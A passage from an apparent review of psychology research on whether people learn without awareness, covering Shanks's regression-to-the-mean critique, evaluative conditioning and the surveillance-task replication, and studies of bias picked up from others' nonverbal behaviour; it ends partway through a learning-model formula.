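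When a group as a whole shows some awareness, researchers often analyse only the people who scored at or below chance on the awareness test, to see whether they still learned. This practice is known as post hoc selection. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, traces it back to the nineteenth century and argues that learning in these people cannot support the conclusion that they learned unconsciously.

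He demonstrates this with 200 simulated participants, each of whom has a single store of knowledge that affects both tests:

performance = 100 × knowledge + 30 × error

awareness = 0.3 × knowledge + a separate error

Knowledge has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and a value of zero means knowing nothing. The errors are random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. Performance might be how many milliseconds faster a person is on repeated displays.

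A participant whose knowledge is exactly 1 would have an awareness score of 0.3 without error. If she guesses badly and her error is −0.5, she scores −0.2 and the researcher classifies her as unaware. Her performance will still be around 100, because bad luck on the awareness test doesn't affect it.

If the simulated participants had no knowledge on average, both tests would average zero. The 200 participants averaged 101 on the performance test, and those who scored zero or less on the awareness test still averaged 64 on performance, with a 95% confidence interval from 43 to 85. The model contains no unconscious process, but a researcher who found this pattern in real data might report unconscious learning.

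The cause is regression to the mean: people with extreme scores on one measure tend to be less extreme on any other measure that does not correlate with it perfectly. If both scores are in standard deviations from their averages, then:

expected performance = correlation × awareness

In the simulation, awareness scores and performance had a correlation of 0.28. The quarter of participants with the lowest awareness scores were about 1.3 standard deviations below average on the awareness test, so their performance should be only 0.28 × 1.3, or about 0.36, standard deviations below average. The weaker the correlation, the more the "unaware" group will perform like everyone else, so even an awareness test with random results would label many learners as unaware.

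If many people who score low on an awareness test are unlucky rather than unaware, they should improve when tested again. Shanks checked this with data from 40 people who had done a contextual cuing task and then had to say which quarter of the screen a missing target belonged in. Guessing would give 25% correct. In the first half of the test, 14 people scored 25% or less, although they had been 116 milliseconds faster on repeated displays. In the second half, nine of them improved and only two got worse, with an average gain of eight percentage points. Scores on the two halves correlated at only 0.37, so luck played a large part in who counted as unaware.

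The regression account predicts that people with low awareness should show somewhat less learning than average if awareness and learning are positively correlated. But in these data, the 14 people with low awareness showed a larger effect than the whole group, whose average was 81 milliseconds. The difference was not significant, and Shanks attributes it to sampling error, but larger studies could test the prediction properly.

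He recommends using one set of awareness trials to select people and another to check that they perform at chance. The odd and even trials of a single test could serve as the two sets. Avoiding selection would be better still, for example by shortening the training until the whole group is unaware but still shows learning.

Shanks and St. John reviewed experiments on learning under general anaesthesia, which should make patients unaware of what they hear. The results conflicted. In one experiment, patients heard words such as "yellow" and "green" during surgery, and when later asked to name colours, they were more likely than other patients to name those. Another team found that anaesthetised patients had learned pairs of words, but a repeat with a different anaesthetic did not reproduce the result. Some patients may also have been partly conscious. In the repeat study, the researchers had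 to exclude three people who remembered the words.

Researchers could also look for a condition that affects conscious and unconscious learning in opposite ways, which would not require proving that people were completely unaware of what they had learned. Hayes and Broadbent seemed to find one in 1988. Participants chose how friendly to be towards a computer "person" and tried to make it friendly in return. In one version, the computer's attitude depended on the participant's latest choice, and people could explain how it worked. In the other, it depended on the choice before that, and people explained it poorly. When the experimenters changed the formula that determined the computer's attitude, people generally had more trouble adapting in the second version. But if they also had to produce random letters or digits, they had more trouble in the first, as if the extra task had interfered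 with conscious learning but not unconscious learning. In 1993 Green and Shanks could not replicate this. In their experiments, the change affected both versions about equally, with or without the extra task.

### Large samples and amnesic patients

Low power cannot explain every result that favours unconscious learning. Colagiuri and Livesey tested 766 people on contextual cuing and found a correlation of 0.03 between recognition scores and how much faster people responded to repeated displays. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.04 to 0.10. This excludes the correlation of 0.28 in Shanks's simulation, so at least that version of his model does not fit these data. Colagiuri and Livesey concluded that the speed-up does not depend on recognition.

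Meyen and colleagues offer several other explanations for the near-zero correlation. Both measures contain a lot of noise, which would hide much of any true relationship. Colagiuri and Livesey also averaged search times over the whole experiment. Two people might recognise the displays equally well by the end, but the one who learned them sooner would have a larger average speed-up. The relationship may also be nonlinear, since at some point better recognition can no longer make people faster. When Meyen and colleagues analysed participants individually, search times were significantly more informative than recognition for 48 of the 766, or 6.3%, where chance alone would produce about 5%. This is a good reply to the claim that most people had extra unconscious knowledge, but the near-zero correlation is still a problem for the view that conscious recognition drives the effect.

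Another line of research studies amnesic patients. Many of them are very poor at recalling what they have studied but can learn motor skills almost normally, which has led many researchers to believe that the brain has separate memory systems. Reber (2013), a review by the neuroscientist Paul Reber (not Arthur Reber, who studied artificial grammars), notes that it is a problem to define implicit memory by the absence of awareness, because nobody can prove that awareness is absent. The alternative is to define declarative memory as whatever depends on a system in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the brain that includes the hippocampus, and to class all other memory as nondeclarative. This makes the distinction precise, but it leaves open how the two kinds of memory differ in operation, including whether people are aware of what they have learned.

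Shanks and St. John largely set aside this evidence from amnesic patients because hardly anyone had tested what the patients were aware of while learning. A patient may forget an experiment in which a tone came before an electric shock and still know that the tone means a shock is coming. Some studies of contextual cuing have found that memory-impaired patients differ from healthy people on the task and others have not, so it does not settle the question.

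Clark and Squire studied eye-blink conditioning in amnesic patients and healthy people. In this kind of conditioning, people learn to blink at a sound that comes before a puff of air. When the sound overlapped with the puff, participants who seemed unaware of the connection still learned to blink. When there was a gap between the two, only aware participants learned. Shanks points out that awareness and conditioning were almost uncorrelated with the overlap but had a correlation of about 0.7 with the gap, so regression to the mean would produce the same pattern. He admits that this does not explain why the correlations were so different. Separate memory systems might explain the difference, but the low correlation is not independent evidence for them.

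### Knowing that a string is right and knowing why

A fluent English speaker can tell at once that "a red big car" sounds wrong, but may have no idea why. Zoltán Dienes and Ryan Scott proposed in 2005 that experiments on implicit learning should separate judgement knowledge from structural knowledge. Judgement knowledge is knowing whether a particular item is right or wrong, and structural knowledge is what that judgement is based on, such as a rule or a memory of earlier items. The speaker's judgement knowledge is conscious, but their structural knowledge may not be.

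To measure this, experimenters ask after each answer whether the person guessed, had an intuition, remembered something or applied a rule. Above-chance answers in each category have a different interpretation:

| Reported basis | Knows that the answer is right | Knows why |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | No | No |
| Intuition | Yes | No |
| Memory or rule | Yes | Yes |

By the guessing criterion, people have unconscious knowledge if they do better than chance when they believe they are guessing. *Implicit learning of unfamiliar tone sandhi patterns in lexical recognition* also describes a zero-correlation criterion, which people meet if they are no more confident about right answers than about wrong ones. Both criteria test whether people know that they know. A person who recognises 55% of displays while feeling unsure of every answer would pass Vadillo and colleagues' test of awareness but might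 count as unaware by these criteria. Part of the dispute is therefore about which kind of test should define "awareness".

Some artificial grammar experiments meet the guessing criterion. In *Implicit Learning of Recursive Context-Free Grammars*, people who thought they were guessing still tended to pick the grammatical item. They were also quite likely to pick it when they were trying to choose the ungrammatical one, which suggests they had little conscious control over what they knew. But reports of guessing, like other subjective measures, depend partly on how cautious a person is.

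Studies of second-language learning have not met the guessing criterion so clearly. In 2005 John Williams taught people four new words for "the" and told them that two were for near things and two for far things. He did not tell them that the choice also depended on whether the thing was alive. For example, *gi* went with a nearby dog and *ro* with a nearby vase. Participants heard the words in English sentences and later chose between new phrases, such as "gi bees" or "ro bees". Even those who could not report the rule did better than chance.

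Later experiments of this kind have often failed to find the effect. Williams and Xue (2024), in *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, note that only two of 11 studies found learning among people who could not report the rule afterwards. Six studies analysed what participants said each answer was based on. All six found above-chance accuracy for answers attributed to intuition, but none found it for answers attributed to guessing. Four of these analyses included participants who might have worked out the rule.

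Williams and Xue tested 90 English speakers and looked separately at those who neither reported the rule nor recognised it when the experimenters explained it. These people did better than chance when they said they were using intuition or memory, but not when they said they were guessing. A second analysis suggested that their answers may have depended on how similar each test item was to the training items. Someone who had heard "gi dog" and "gi cow" might feel that "gi bees" sounded right because bees resemble dogs and cows more than they resemble vases. That person would have learned something useful without intending to, and might be unable to explain it, but would not necessarily have unconscious knowledge of a rule about living things.

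More exposure does not remove the need for awareness, at least not quickly. In *Can adults learn L2 grammar after prolonged exposure under incidental conditions?*, Kenanidis, Dąbrowska and colleagues (2023) taught English speakers the vocabulary of an invented language over five sessions without explaining its grammar. The participants steadily learned more words, but their understanding of the grammar improved only a little, and only for sentences in the usual word order. German speakers did better in a second experiment with six sessions, but they still had trouble with the endings that mark a noun's role in the sentence. Those who were more aware of the grammar tended to do better. Awareness may have helped them learn, but people who had learned more would also have had more to notice.

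### Can reports of awareness be wrong?

Critics of unconscious learning usually worry that people know more than they report, but people may also report knowledge that did not guide their answers. In a recent study, *Consciousness seeks simplicity*, participants learned artificial grammars made up of letters, faces or body movements, then judged new strings and rated how aware they were of the basis for each judgement. They reported more awareness when a string contained repetitions, even after the analysis controlled for the effect of repetitions on their answers and accuracy. The proposed explanation is that people cannot observe the true basis of a judgement, so they attribute it to whatever stands out most.

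This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's view that people infer the causes of their own behaviour, and it weakens any argument that learning must have been conscious because people could say something about it. It matters less for the contextual cuing results, where people recognised displays without having to explain anything. Repetitions are also among the few features that people clearly learn from artificial grammars, so some of the reports may have been accurate.

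The two sides still disagree about whether people learn anything beyond what a good enough test of awareness would detect, but they agree on several points. *Consciousness seeks simplicity* defends unconscious knowledge but acknowledges that participants always report some conscious fragments. Shanks and St. John, who found no satisfactory evidence of unconscious learning, accept that people often cannot state the rules behind material they have learned to handle. Nobody disputes that participants get faster or more accurate by picking up regularities that no one told them to look for.

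## Do people come to like things because of what they are paired with?

Evaluative conditioning is a change in how much someone likes a thing that results from pairing it with something else. Heycke (2018), in *Contingency Awareness in Evaluative Conditioning*, gives the example of a traveller choosing between unfamiliar brands of bottled water. If she has seen one brand on a poster with puppies and another in a dirty bin, she may prefer the first.

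This definition, which Jan De Houwer proposed in 2007, describes an effect without specifying the mental process that produces it. The traveller may have formed a mental link between the water and the puppies, she may have concluded that the company is nice, or she may remember the poster when she sees the bottle. All three would count as evaluative conditioning. If the term meant an automatic process of forming links, researchers would have to establish how a change in liking came about before they could apply the term to it.

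In an early experiment, published in 1957, Staats and Staats showed participants nonsense syllables while the experimenter read out words for them to repeat. Each syllable appeared 16 times with a different word each time, but some syllables came only with pleasant words and others only with unpleasant ones. Participants later rated the syllables paired with pleasant words as more pleasant. The effect remained when Staats and Staats left out people who reported noticing a connection, and they concluded that people can learn these pleasant or unpleasant meanings without awareness. Other researchers have since found evaluative conditioning, a change in liking caused by pairing, with pictures, smells, flavours and sounds.

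Studies still found the effect after dealing with two objections. Some psychologists had suspected that it came from how experimenters matched the items, or that it would disappear with proper control groups. *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010) combined 214 studies and estimated an average effect of d = 0.52 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.58). About 70% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than sampling error, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the circumstances.

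The effect of pairing on liking was larger when contingency awareness (knowing which items were paired) was high. It was also larger when the pleasant or unpleasant item was visible rather than subliminal, and when people rated their liking directly. It was smaller after the neutral item had appeared alone for a while. According to Heycke, contingency awareness was the best statistical predictor of the effect among these factors.

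A correlation between awareness of a pairing and a change in liking does not show that the awareness causes the change. Lovibond and Shanks distinguished two possibilities in 2002. Learning might first make people aware of the pairing, and this awareness might then change what they like. Or a single learning process might produce both the awareness and the change in liking, without either causing the other.

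### Remembering the pairs

Several early studies found evaluative conditioning in people who could not pick out the picture that had accompanied a neutral item. But someone may forget the picture and still know that it was pleasant. In 2009 Stahl, Unkelbach and Corneille reported experiments in which the effect appeared only when participants could say whether the accompanying picture had been pleasant or unpleasant. Pleyers and colleagues had argued in 2007 for testing awareness separately for each pair, because one or two remembered pairs could produce an effect in a person who seems unaware overall. When they did this, they found the effect only for remembered pairs.

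Testing whether participants remember the pairs can overstate the importance of memory. A participant who has forgotten a pair may reason that she likes the item, so it probably came with something nice. If the conditioning worked, her guess will be right and the researcher will count the pair as remembered. If it failed, she is more likely to guess wrong and the pair will count as forgotten. Conditioning will then seem to work better for remembered pairs, even if awareness of the pairing had no effect.

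Ingendahl, Woitzel and colleagues (2023), in *From Deviant Likes to Reversed Effects*, identified another bias against finding unaware effects. Suppose a participant who is afraid of dogs sees a brand with a puppy. She comes to dislike the brand and, when asked, correctly remembers that it came with something she found unpleasant. The experimenter has listed the puppy as pleasant, so her answer counts as wrong and she counts as unaware. Her dislike of the brand looks like an unaware effect in the wrong direction. In the picture set that Stahl, Unkelbach and Corneille used, about 4% of people would probably see a typical "unpleasant" picture as neutral or pleasant. This may explain why the effect for unaware pairs was negative in all four of their experiments, though it was significant in only one.

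Ingendahl and colleagues designed a measure that corrects for how each participant feels about the pictures. Across four preregistered experiments with 502 people in total, they still found no evidence of evaluative conditioning without awareness.

Hütter and colleagues tried in 2012 to separate memory from liking by comparing people's answers under two sets of instructions. Their statistical model suggested that some items had become more or less likeable even when people didn't remember the pairs. Later studies had mixed results, though a meta-analysis of 12 experiments indicated a small effect. However, Hütter and De Houwer found in 2017 that the same method gave a positive result when participants had only read which items would go together. Those participants must have been conscious of the pairings, so the method probably does not isolate unaware learning.

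### The surveillance task

The most cited evidence for evaluative conditioning without awareness comes from the surveillance task, which Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced in 2001. Participants play a security guard watching a stream of words and pictures, and press a key whenever a target appears. Two cartoon creatures from *Pokémon* also appear occasionally, one always beside something pleasant, such as the word "relaxing", and the other always beside something unpleasant, such as "harmful". The pairings are in plain view, but participants are busy looking for the target.

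Afterwards, Olson and Fazio used two open questions to ask participants whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary and whether they had noticed anything systematic about which words and images appeared together. They classed participants as aware, and excluded them, only if their answers correctly described both pairings. Someone who wrote only that one creature always came with nice words counted as unaware. The remaining participants preferred the creature that had appeared with pleasant things.

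Moran, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, found 23 published studies that used the task to look for such effects. The average effect was g = 0.20 (g is d with a small correction for sample size). Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a common sign of publication bias. A statistical model that allowed for this bias reduced the estimate to 0.07, which was no longer significant.

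A preregistered replication then included 1,478 people in 12 laboratories. Olson's laboratory took part, and the two original researchers approved the procedure. The method was close to the original but not identical, because they had recommended several changes to make the effect as likely as possible to appear, including less familiar creatures and a delay before the preference test.

Participants saw 430 screens for 1.5 seconds each. Only 40 contained a critical pair, 20 for each creature. Participants then filled in two questionnaires and made a series of quick choices between images, including ten choices that involved one or both creatures. Their choices gave a preference score from −10 to 10.

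Moran and colleagues planned four analyses that used different rules for excluding people as aware:

| Who counted as aware | People left | Effect (g) among people left | Effect (g) among aware people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule: described both pairings correctly | 1,340 | 0.12 (0.05 to 0.20) | 0.30 |
| Mentioned any systematic pairing | 1,007 | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13) | 0.33 |
| When asked directly, said that one creature had always come with pleasant things and one with unpleasant things | 755 | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.13) | 0.24 |
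| Said this and also identified which creature was which | 1,060 | 0.05 (−0.03 to 0.13) | 0.37 |

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals. Of the four rules, only the original gave a significant effect, and that effect was less than half the 0.27 that Olson and Fazio had found.

Two effects may not differ reliably even when only one is significant. A direct comparison of the results under the four rules found no significant difference. In a reply printed with the paper, Olson and Fazio therefore called it an "unqualified replication". They pointed out that the effect went in the predicted direction in 11 of the 12 laboratories under the original rule, and in 10, 9 and 11 under the others. They also argued that stricter rules may exclude people who were unaware of the pairings but used their new liking for a creature to guess what it had appeared with.

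Seven members of the replication team disagreed in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?* (Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues, 2022), objecting that the comparison between rules used overlapping groups. The 1,340 people who counted as unaware under the first rule included all 1,007 who counted as unaware under the second. The other 333 had noticed something about the pairings but had not described both correctly.

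When Kurdi and colleagues separated these groups, the effect was 0.31 in the 110 fully aware people, 0.36 in the 333 partly aware people and 0.05 in the 1,007 unaware people. This time the difference between groups was significant. The partly aware people can account for most of the effect under the original rule, as a weighted average shows:

(1,007 × 0.05 + 333 × 0.36) ÷ 1,340 = 0.13

That is almost exactly the 0.12 the replication found under Olson and Fazio's rule. Excluding the partly aware people reduces that 0.12 to 0.05.

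Kurdi and colleagues also excluded everyone whom any of the four rules classed as aware. Among the 665 people left, the effect was 0.00, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.10. A group of this size had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20, the average in the published studies, so an effect that large is unlikely, but a much smaller one is harder to rule out. Under standard assumptions, the data were about 23 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one (the Bayes factor), but this ratio fell below 2 when any real effect was assumed to be small.

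The awareness questions worked poorly. Nearly half of the participants had a combination of results that should not occur if the four rules reliably measured the same thing, such as counting as aware under a rule that few people met but unaware under one that many people met. The proportion of participants who counted as aware under the second of the four rules ranged from 15% in one laboratory to 74% in another.

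Unreliable awareness questions usually make unaware learning easier to find, because of the regression to the mean that Shanks described. Asking the questions only at the end usually does too. The near absence of an effect under the stricter rules therefore counts against unaware conditioning.

Olson and Fazio argue, however, that if the people on whom the conditioning worked best were also best at guessing the pairings, the strict rules would remove the people who showed unaware learning. This is a serious problem for the third and fourth rules, which relied on direct questions that told people what the pairings might have been. It is less serious for the second rule, because people had to mention a pairing without such a prompt, and the effect under that rule was also only 0.05.

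Even if the effect of 0.12 were real, a study would need 547 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The published studies had a median power of only 14%, but 48% of them reported significant results, which also suggests selective publication.

### Pairings people cannot see

Questions asked after the experiment can show what people remember, but not what they were aware of during learning. Researchers can avoid this problem by presenting one item of each pair subliminally. If people never consciously saw a brand name, for example, they cannot have known that it was paired with a puppy.

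Heycke reviewed studies that had tried this or used closely related procedures. Across 37 results, the average effect was d = 0.45, nearly as large as the average for evaluative conditioning in general. The estimate did not correct for publication bias, and the studies themselves had weaknesses. Some did not test whether people could see the hidden items, and others asked only whether participants had noticed anything unusual. In one set of experiments that did test visibility, about a third of the participants correctly named at least one supposedly hidden letter. Several studies showed one group only pleasant items and another group only unpleasant ones, so the groups' moods could explain the difference.

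The results also tended to become less clear as the methods improved. In 1994, De Houwer and colleagues found evaluative conditioning with pleasant and unpleasant words shown for 29 milliseconds. They then ran four more experiments, three of them with a strict visibility test, and found the effect in only two.

Stahl, Haaf and Corneille published six experiments in 2016 under conditions that might have favoured a subliminal effect. They flashed the neutral item briefly and showed the pleasant or unpleasant one for longer. After each trial, participants tried to pick the flashed item from a set. They did slightly better than chance, so the items were not perfectly hidden, but the researchers found no evaluative conditioning in any single experiment or in the six combined.

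Two other teams hid the neutral items in different ways. Högden, Hütter and Unkelbach showed an item to one eye and a rapidly changing pattern to the other, which can keep a picture out of awareness for well over a second. In four studies, they found evaluative conditioning for visible items but not for hidden ones. Dedonder and colleagues showed items either near the centre of vision or far to the side, where people seemed unable to learn the pairings consciously. Liking changed only for the items near the centre.

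The main result on the other side came from Rydell and colleagues in 2006. Participants learned about a man called Bob over two blocks of 100 trials. In each trial, a pleasant or unpleasant word flashed for 25 milliseconds, followed by Bob's photograph and a description of something good or bad. Participants guessed whether the behaviour was typical of Bob and then found out whether they were right. In one block, Bob turned out to be a good person while all the flashed words were unpleasant. The other block reversed both.

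After each block, participants rated Bob and took an Implicit Association Test (IAT). In this test, people use two keys to sort pictures and words as fast as they can. Bob sometimes shares a key with pleasant words and sometimes with unpleasant ones. Researchers assume that people who are faster when he shares a key with pleasant words have a positive "implicit" attitude to him, even if they don't report it or know about it. In the original study, the ratings followed Bob's behaviour but the IAT results followed the flashed words, so people seemed to like and dislike him at the same time.

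Heycke and his co-workers ran two registered replications. The first tested 51 people in Germany with translated materials. As expected, participants rated Bob much more favourably when he behaved well. But their IAT scores also shifted with his behaviour, by about half a standard deviation in the opposite direction from the flashed words. The data were about 29 times more likely if the flashed words had no influence than if they had the influence Rydell and colleagues reported (a Bayes factor of about 29 to 1).

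The flashed words in that experiment were not fully subliminal. When participants were asked to pick the 20 flashed words from a list of 40, they found 12.5 on average, where guessing would give 10. Recognising some of the words should have made it easier for the words to affect them, so it cannot explain why the effect was missing. The second replication took place in the United States with the original English materials, and the experimenters adjusted the timing in advance so that people would not recognise the words. Again, IAT scores did not shift in line with the flashed words.

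### Links or beliefs?

The argument over awareness matters because the main theories of evaluative conditioning make different predictions about whether it is needed. On an associative account, seeing two things together activates the mental representations of both, and repetition strengthens a link between them. After bottled water has been repeatedly paired with puppies, seeing the water brings back some of the good feeling the puppies produce. The link forms whether or not the person thinks the pairing means anything, and most supporters of this account believe it can form without awareness.

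Few theorists now think that associative links explain the whole effect. The best-known associative theory, Gawronski and Bodenhausen's associative-propositional evaluation model, adds a second process of conscious reasoning. Olson and Fazio propose instead that when water is shown with puppies, people feel pleasure at the puppies and mistake it for a reaction to the water. This should happen most easily when the two appear close together and at the same time, and when people do not realise where the feeling came from. On this view, awareness may even weaken the effect.

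A propositional account replaces the link with a belief, which can be true or false, about how the two things are related, such as "this company looks after animals". People must be aware of the pairing at the time to form the belief, but they need not remember it later or realise that it affects what they buy. The account is therefore compatible with Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people often do not know what influenced them.

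The accounts also differ on whether the kind of relation matters. Suppose people see two health products, each paired with the same unpleasant symptom, and learn that one causes the symptom and the other prevents it. A link alone should make people dislike both products, whereas reasoning about the relation should make them prefer the one that prevents the symptom. Heycke cites work by Hu, Gawronski and Balas (2017) in which people did evaluate that product more favourably.

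If liking depends on beliefs, people should not need to experience the pairings. In Hütter and De Houwer's 2017 study, reading that an item would appear with something pleasant or unpleasant was enough to change people's responses to it. A theory in which links grow through repeated exposure does not predict this. Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model can accommodate it, because reasoning may also create associations, but in that case conscious reasoning produces the change.

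The accounts also disagree about pairings that people have reason to disregard. On the propositional account, a pairing should have little effect if people believe it is false or uninformative, while on the associative account a link should form anyway. In each block of the Bob experiments, Bob appeared with 50 good and 50 bad behaviours, so simple links should have roughly cancelled out. Instead, participants' ratings depended on which behaviours they had learned were typical of him, as did their IAT results in the German replication.

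This supports the idea that people take truth into account, but it is an imperfect test of what happens when pairings are uninformative. Learning that cruelty is *not* typical of Bob suggests that he is kind, so the feedback made a bad behaviour evidence of good character. A better test would be to tell participants that a computer had paired the items at random, then check whether their preferences still changed.

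Associative accounts have trouble explaining the effects of relations and instructions, and why studies have repeatedly failed to find conditioning without awareness. Adding a reasoning process explains the effects of relations and instructions but makes the theory hard to test. In Gawronski and Bodenhausen's model, links can influence beliefs and beliefs can influence links, so the model can fit almost any combination of ratings and IAT scores. Its most distinctive remaining prediction is that links can form without awareness, and the evidence for that is weak.

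The propositional account does not easily explain why ordinary pairings affect what people like. Most people know that an advertiser chose to show the puppies with the water, and that the puppies are not evidence of its quality. It is not obvious what belief they could form that would make the water seem better. They may treat the pairing as a clue to quality even when they have little reason to. Ingendahl and colleagues point out that participants in an experiment may also work out which answer the researcher expects and give it, without any change in what they like. If this is common, some of the average effect of 0.52 is not a change in liking.

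Hütter and Sweldens found that liking changed without memory for the pairs only when the two items were on screen together. When one followed the other, only the memory-dependent effect remained. Olson and Fazio's explanation predicts this difference, but the propositional account does not. However, Hütter's method may not isolate unaware learning. Stahl and Heycke also found that timing mattered when people had forgotten exactly which picture an item had appeared with, but the effect still required them to remember whether the picture was pleasant.

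Heycke notes that nobody has published the propositional view as a single specific theory, which makes it hard to refute. If people show an effect but cannot report the pairings, a supporter can always say that they were aware of the pairings at the time and forgot them. The subliminal experiments are so important because a reliable effect with items that people could not see would be strong evidence against the propositional view.

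A third possibility is that people store the pairs in memory and consult them when they make a judgement. The traveller sees the bottle, remembers the puppies and likes the water more. This explains why the effect depends so heavily on memory, and it doesn't require her to believe that puppies make water better. But it can explain why people prefer a product that prevents symptoms only if they also remember how the product and the symptoms were related.

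## Do people absorb attitudes from other people's gestures and word choice?

In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport suggested that children can pick up a prejudice from the atmosphere around them even if their parents never teach it. If a father stiffens whenever one neighbour appears and relaxes when another does, his child sees the first neighbour paired with something unpleasant and the second with something pleasant, much as in a conditioning experiment. This is the closest human parallel to a model that picks up a trait from another model's output, because the attitude passes from one learner to another through behaviour that does not state it.

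### Silent television clips

In *The Subtle Transmission of Race Bias via Televised Nonverbal Behavior*, Weisbuch, Pauker and Ambady (2009) first checked whether nonverbal behaviour on popular American television favours white characters over black ones. They took ten-second clips from 11 shows whose black and white characters had similar status, removed the sound and cropped out the character of interest. Twenty-three students who had never seen the shows rated how well the people still on screen treated the missing character. On a scale from −3 to 3, white characters averaged 0.16 and black characters −0.04. Other students rated transcripts of the dialogue, and the averages were 0.17 for white characters and 0.04 for black characters. The difference between the transcript ratings was not significant, but with only 30 characters the study could easily have missed a real difference, so some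 of the bias may have been in the words.

Among 53 white students, those who watched the more biased shows tended to have more pro-white scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), with a correlation of 0.28. This is weak evidence of cause, because people choose what they watch. The researchers therefore chose the clips themselves in two experiments, with 62 and 35 white participants. One set of clips showed people treating white characters warmly and black characters coldly, and the other showed the reverse. Participants then took the IAT, believing it belonged to a separate study. Those who had seen the pro-white clips had more pro-white scores, with effect sizes (d) of about 0.5 and 0.8.

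A final experiment with 56 people used a different reaction time test and added a control group that saw people treat both races equally well. Pro-white clips made responses to white faces more positive than in the control group, but did not make responses to black faces more negative. On a questionnaire about prejudice, pro-black clips lowered the average score from 2.26 to 1.83, while pro-white clips left it almost unchanged at 2.22. Viewers therefore seem to have absorbed favouritism more than hostility.

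Weisbuch and colleagues also tested whether people could see the bias if they looked for it. They told another 22 viewers that the clips contained a hidden pattern, then asked whether black or white characters were treated better. About half of the answers were right, as guessing would produce. But with only one answer from each of 22 people, the experiment would have only about a one-in-six chance of a significant result even if 65% of viewers could answer correctly. The IAT averages many responses from each person, so comparing its results with this single question also has the fault that Meyen and colleagues found in research on contextual cuing.

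The main results are also close to the usual limit for statistical significance, a p-value of 0.05. The p-values were 0.047 for the survey of shows, 0.047 for the correlational study, and 0.05 and 0.04 for the two experiments. Well-powered studies of a real effect usually give much smaller values, so four results this close to the limit need replication. No independent laboratory appears to have published a close replication.

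In a follow-up, *Bias Contagion Across Racial Group Boundaries* (Meyers, Williams and colleagues, 2023), a team that included two of the original researchers showed 91 Asian and Pacific Islander students clips in which white characters treated black characters either coldly or warmly. Each student then had a filmed conversation with a black or white experimenter before taking the IAT. Pro-white bias averaged 0.28 after the cold clips and 0.12 after the warm ones, an effect size (d) of just under 0.5. The effect therefore lasted through a short conversation, but the team didn't test the students again later.

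The evidence that the clips changed behaviour was weaker. Judges who watched the conversations without sound saw no overall difference in friendliness. Students who had seen the cold clips seemed less friendly when the conversation turned to reverse discrimination (an average of 0.99 compared with 1.43, on a scale from −4 to 4), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. These students were also at least as cool towards white experimenters as towards black ones, which a new dislike of black people would not explain. Meyers and colleagues suggest that the students had learned to expect unfriendliness between people of different races.

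The best independent support comes from four experiments by Willard, Isaac and Carney (2015), in *Some evidence for the nonverbal contagion of racial bias*. They filmed white people with varying levels of racial bias talking to a black assistant who behaved neutrally. Observers who saw subtle anti-black cues formed worse impressions of the assistant than those who saw pro-black cues. In another experiment, observers who saw anti-black cues also showed more anti-black bias themselves. This is a conceptual rather than a close replication, but it is a better test of transmission in one respect, because the researchers had measured the bias of the people giving the cues.

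Diana Mutz, a professor of communications and political science, warned in Scientific American that the findings do not necessarily reflect how people respond to full shows in everyday viewing, where other influences may outweigh this subtle one.

### Warm and cold treatment

Television viewers already have attitudes about race, so the clips may only have strengthened or activated them. In *"Catching" Social Bias*, Skinner, Meltzoff and Olson (2017) tested whether people's manner can create a preference where none existed. Four- and five-year-olds watched a 30-second video twice. In it, actors greeted two unfamiliar women, one in a black shirt and one in a red shirt, and gave each a toy. The actors said the same words to both women but smiled and leaned towards one while scowling and leaning away from the other. The children then made several choices between the women. Random choices would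 favour each woman 50% of the time.

| Choice in favour of the warmly treated woman | First experiment (67 children) | Second experiment (81 children) |
|---|---|---|
| Liked her better | 67% | 75% |
| Thought she should get a toy | 66% | 69% |
| Used her name for a new object | 63% | 62% |
| Copied what she did with an object | 57% (not significant) | Not tested |

The combined effect was d = 0.52 in the first experiment and 0.59 in the second. In the second, the children also met a "best friend" of each woman. They did not significantly prefer the friend of the warmly treated woman, but 62% copied her action with an object.

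Skinner and colleagues made the cue obvious and excluded 10 children from the first experiment and 17 from the second because they could not say which woman the actor liked better. (Including them weakened the effects slightly.) The experiments therefore show that children pick up preferences nobody has explained to them, but not that they do so without being aware of it. The choices about toys and copying are simple forms of behaviour, though all came within minutes of the video.

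The same team repeated the effect in two further experiments (Skinner, Olson and Meltzoff, 2020, *Acquiring group bias*). This time the children learned that one of the people came from "Blackpine" and the other from "Redvale". They went on to favour the whole group whose member had been treated more warmly.

Scientific American's *How Kids Catch Our Social Biases* describes an earlier study by a separate group, Luigi Castelli and colleagues. White children watched a white actor behave coldly towards a black actor while speaking to him in a friendly or neutral way. The children's attitudes to the black actor were negative whichever words they heard. In a follow-up, their attitudes to a black person they had not seen before were also negative.

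Adults respond similarly but explain their responses differently. *Contagious attitudes*, by Skinner-Dorkenoo, summarises three studies in which more than 1,000 adults watched silent videos of people being warm or cold to a man who always behaved the same. Participants liked him better when others were warm to him. Most denied that this had influenced them and said they were judging his own behaviour. They had seen the smiles and scowls but were unaware of the influence, as in Nisbett and Wilson's examples.

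### Learning from someone's choices

People may even pick up a preference from a list of someone's decisions, without seeing the person's face or hearing their voice. In *Transmission of social bias through observational learning* (Schultner, Lindström and colleagues, 2024), "demonstrators" first read flattering descriptions of one group and unflattering descriptions of another. They then played a money-sharing game in which they repeatedly chose between two players, one from each group, and saw whether the chosen player shared a point. The two groups shared equally often.

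New participants, the observers, never read the descriptions. Each watched up to 160 of one demonstrator's choices and their results, then made their own choices for a cash bonus. In the first experiment, with 290 students, observers chose the favoured group 53% of the time, and the strength of their preference correlated with their demonstrator's at 0.29. In a later experiment that used only strongly biased demonstrators, observers chose the favoured group 61% of the time.

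Schultner and colleagues fitted the choices with a model in which each observed round changes the value an observer places on a player:

new value = old value + a × (payoff − old value) + b × (choice − old value)

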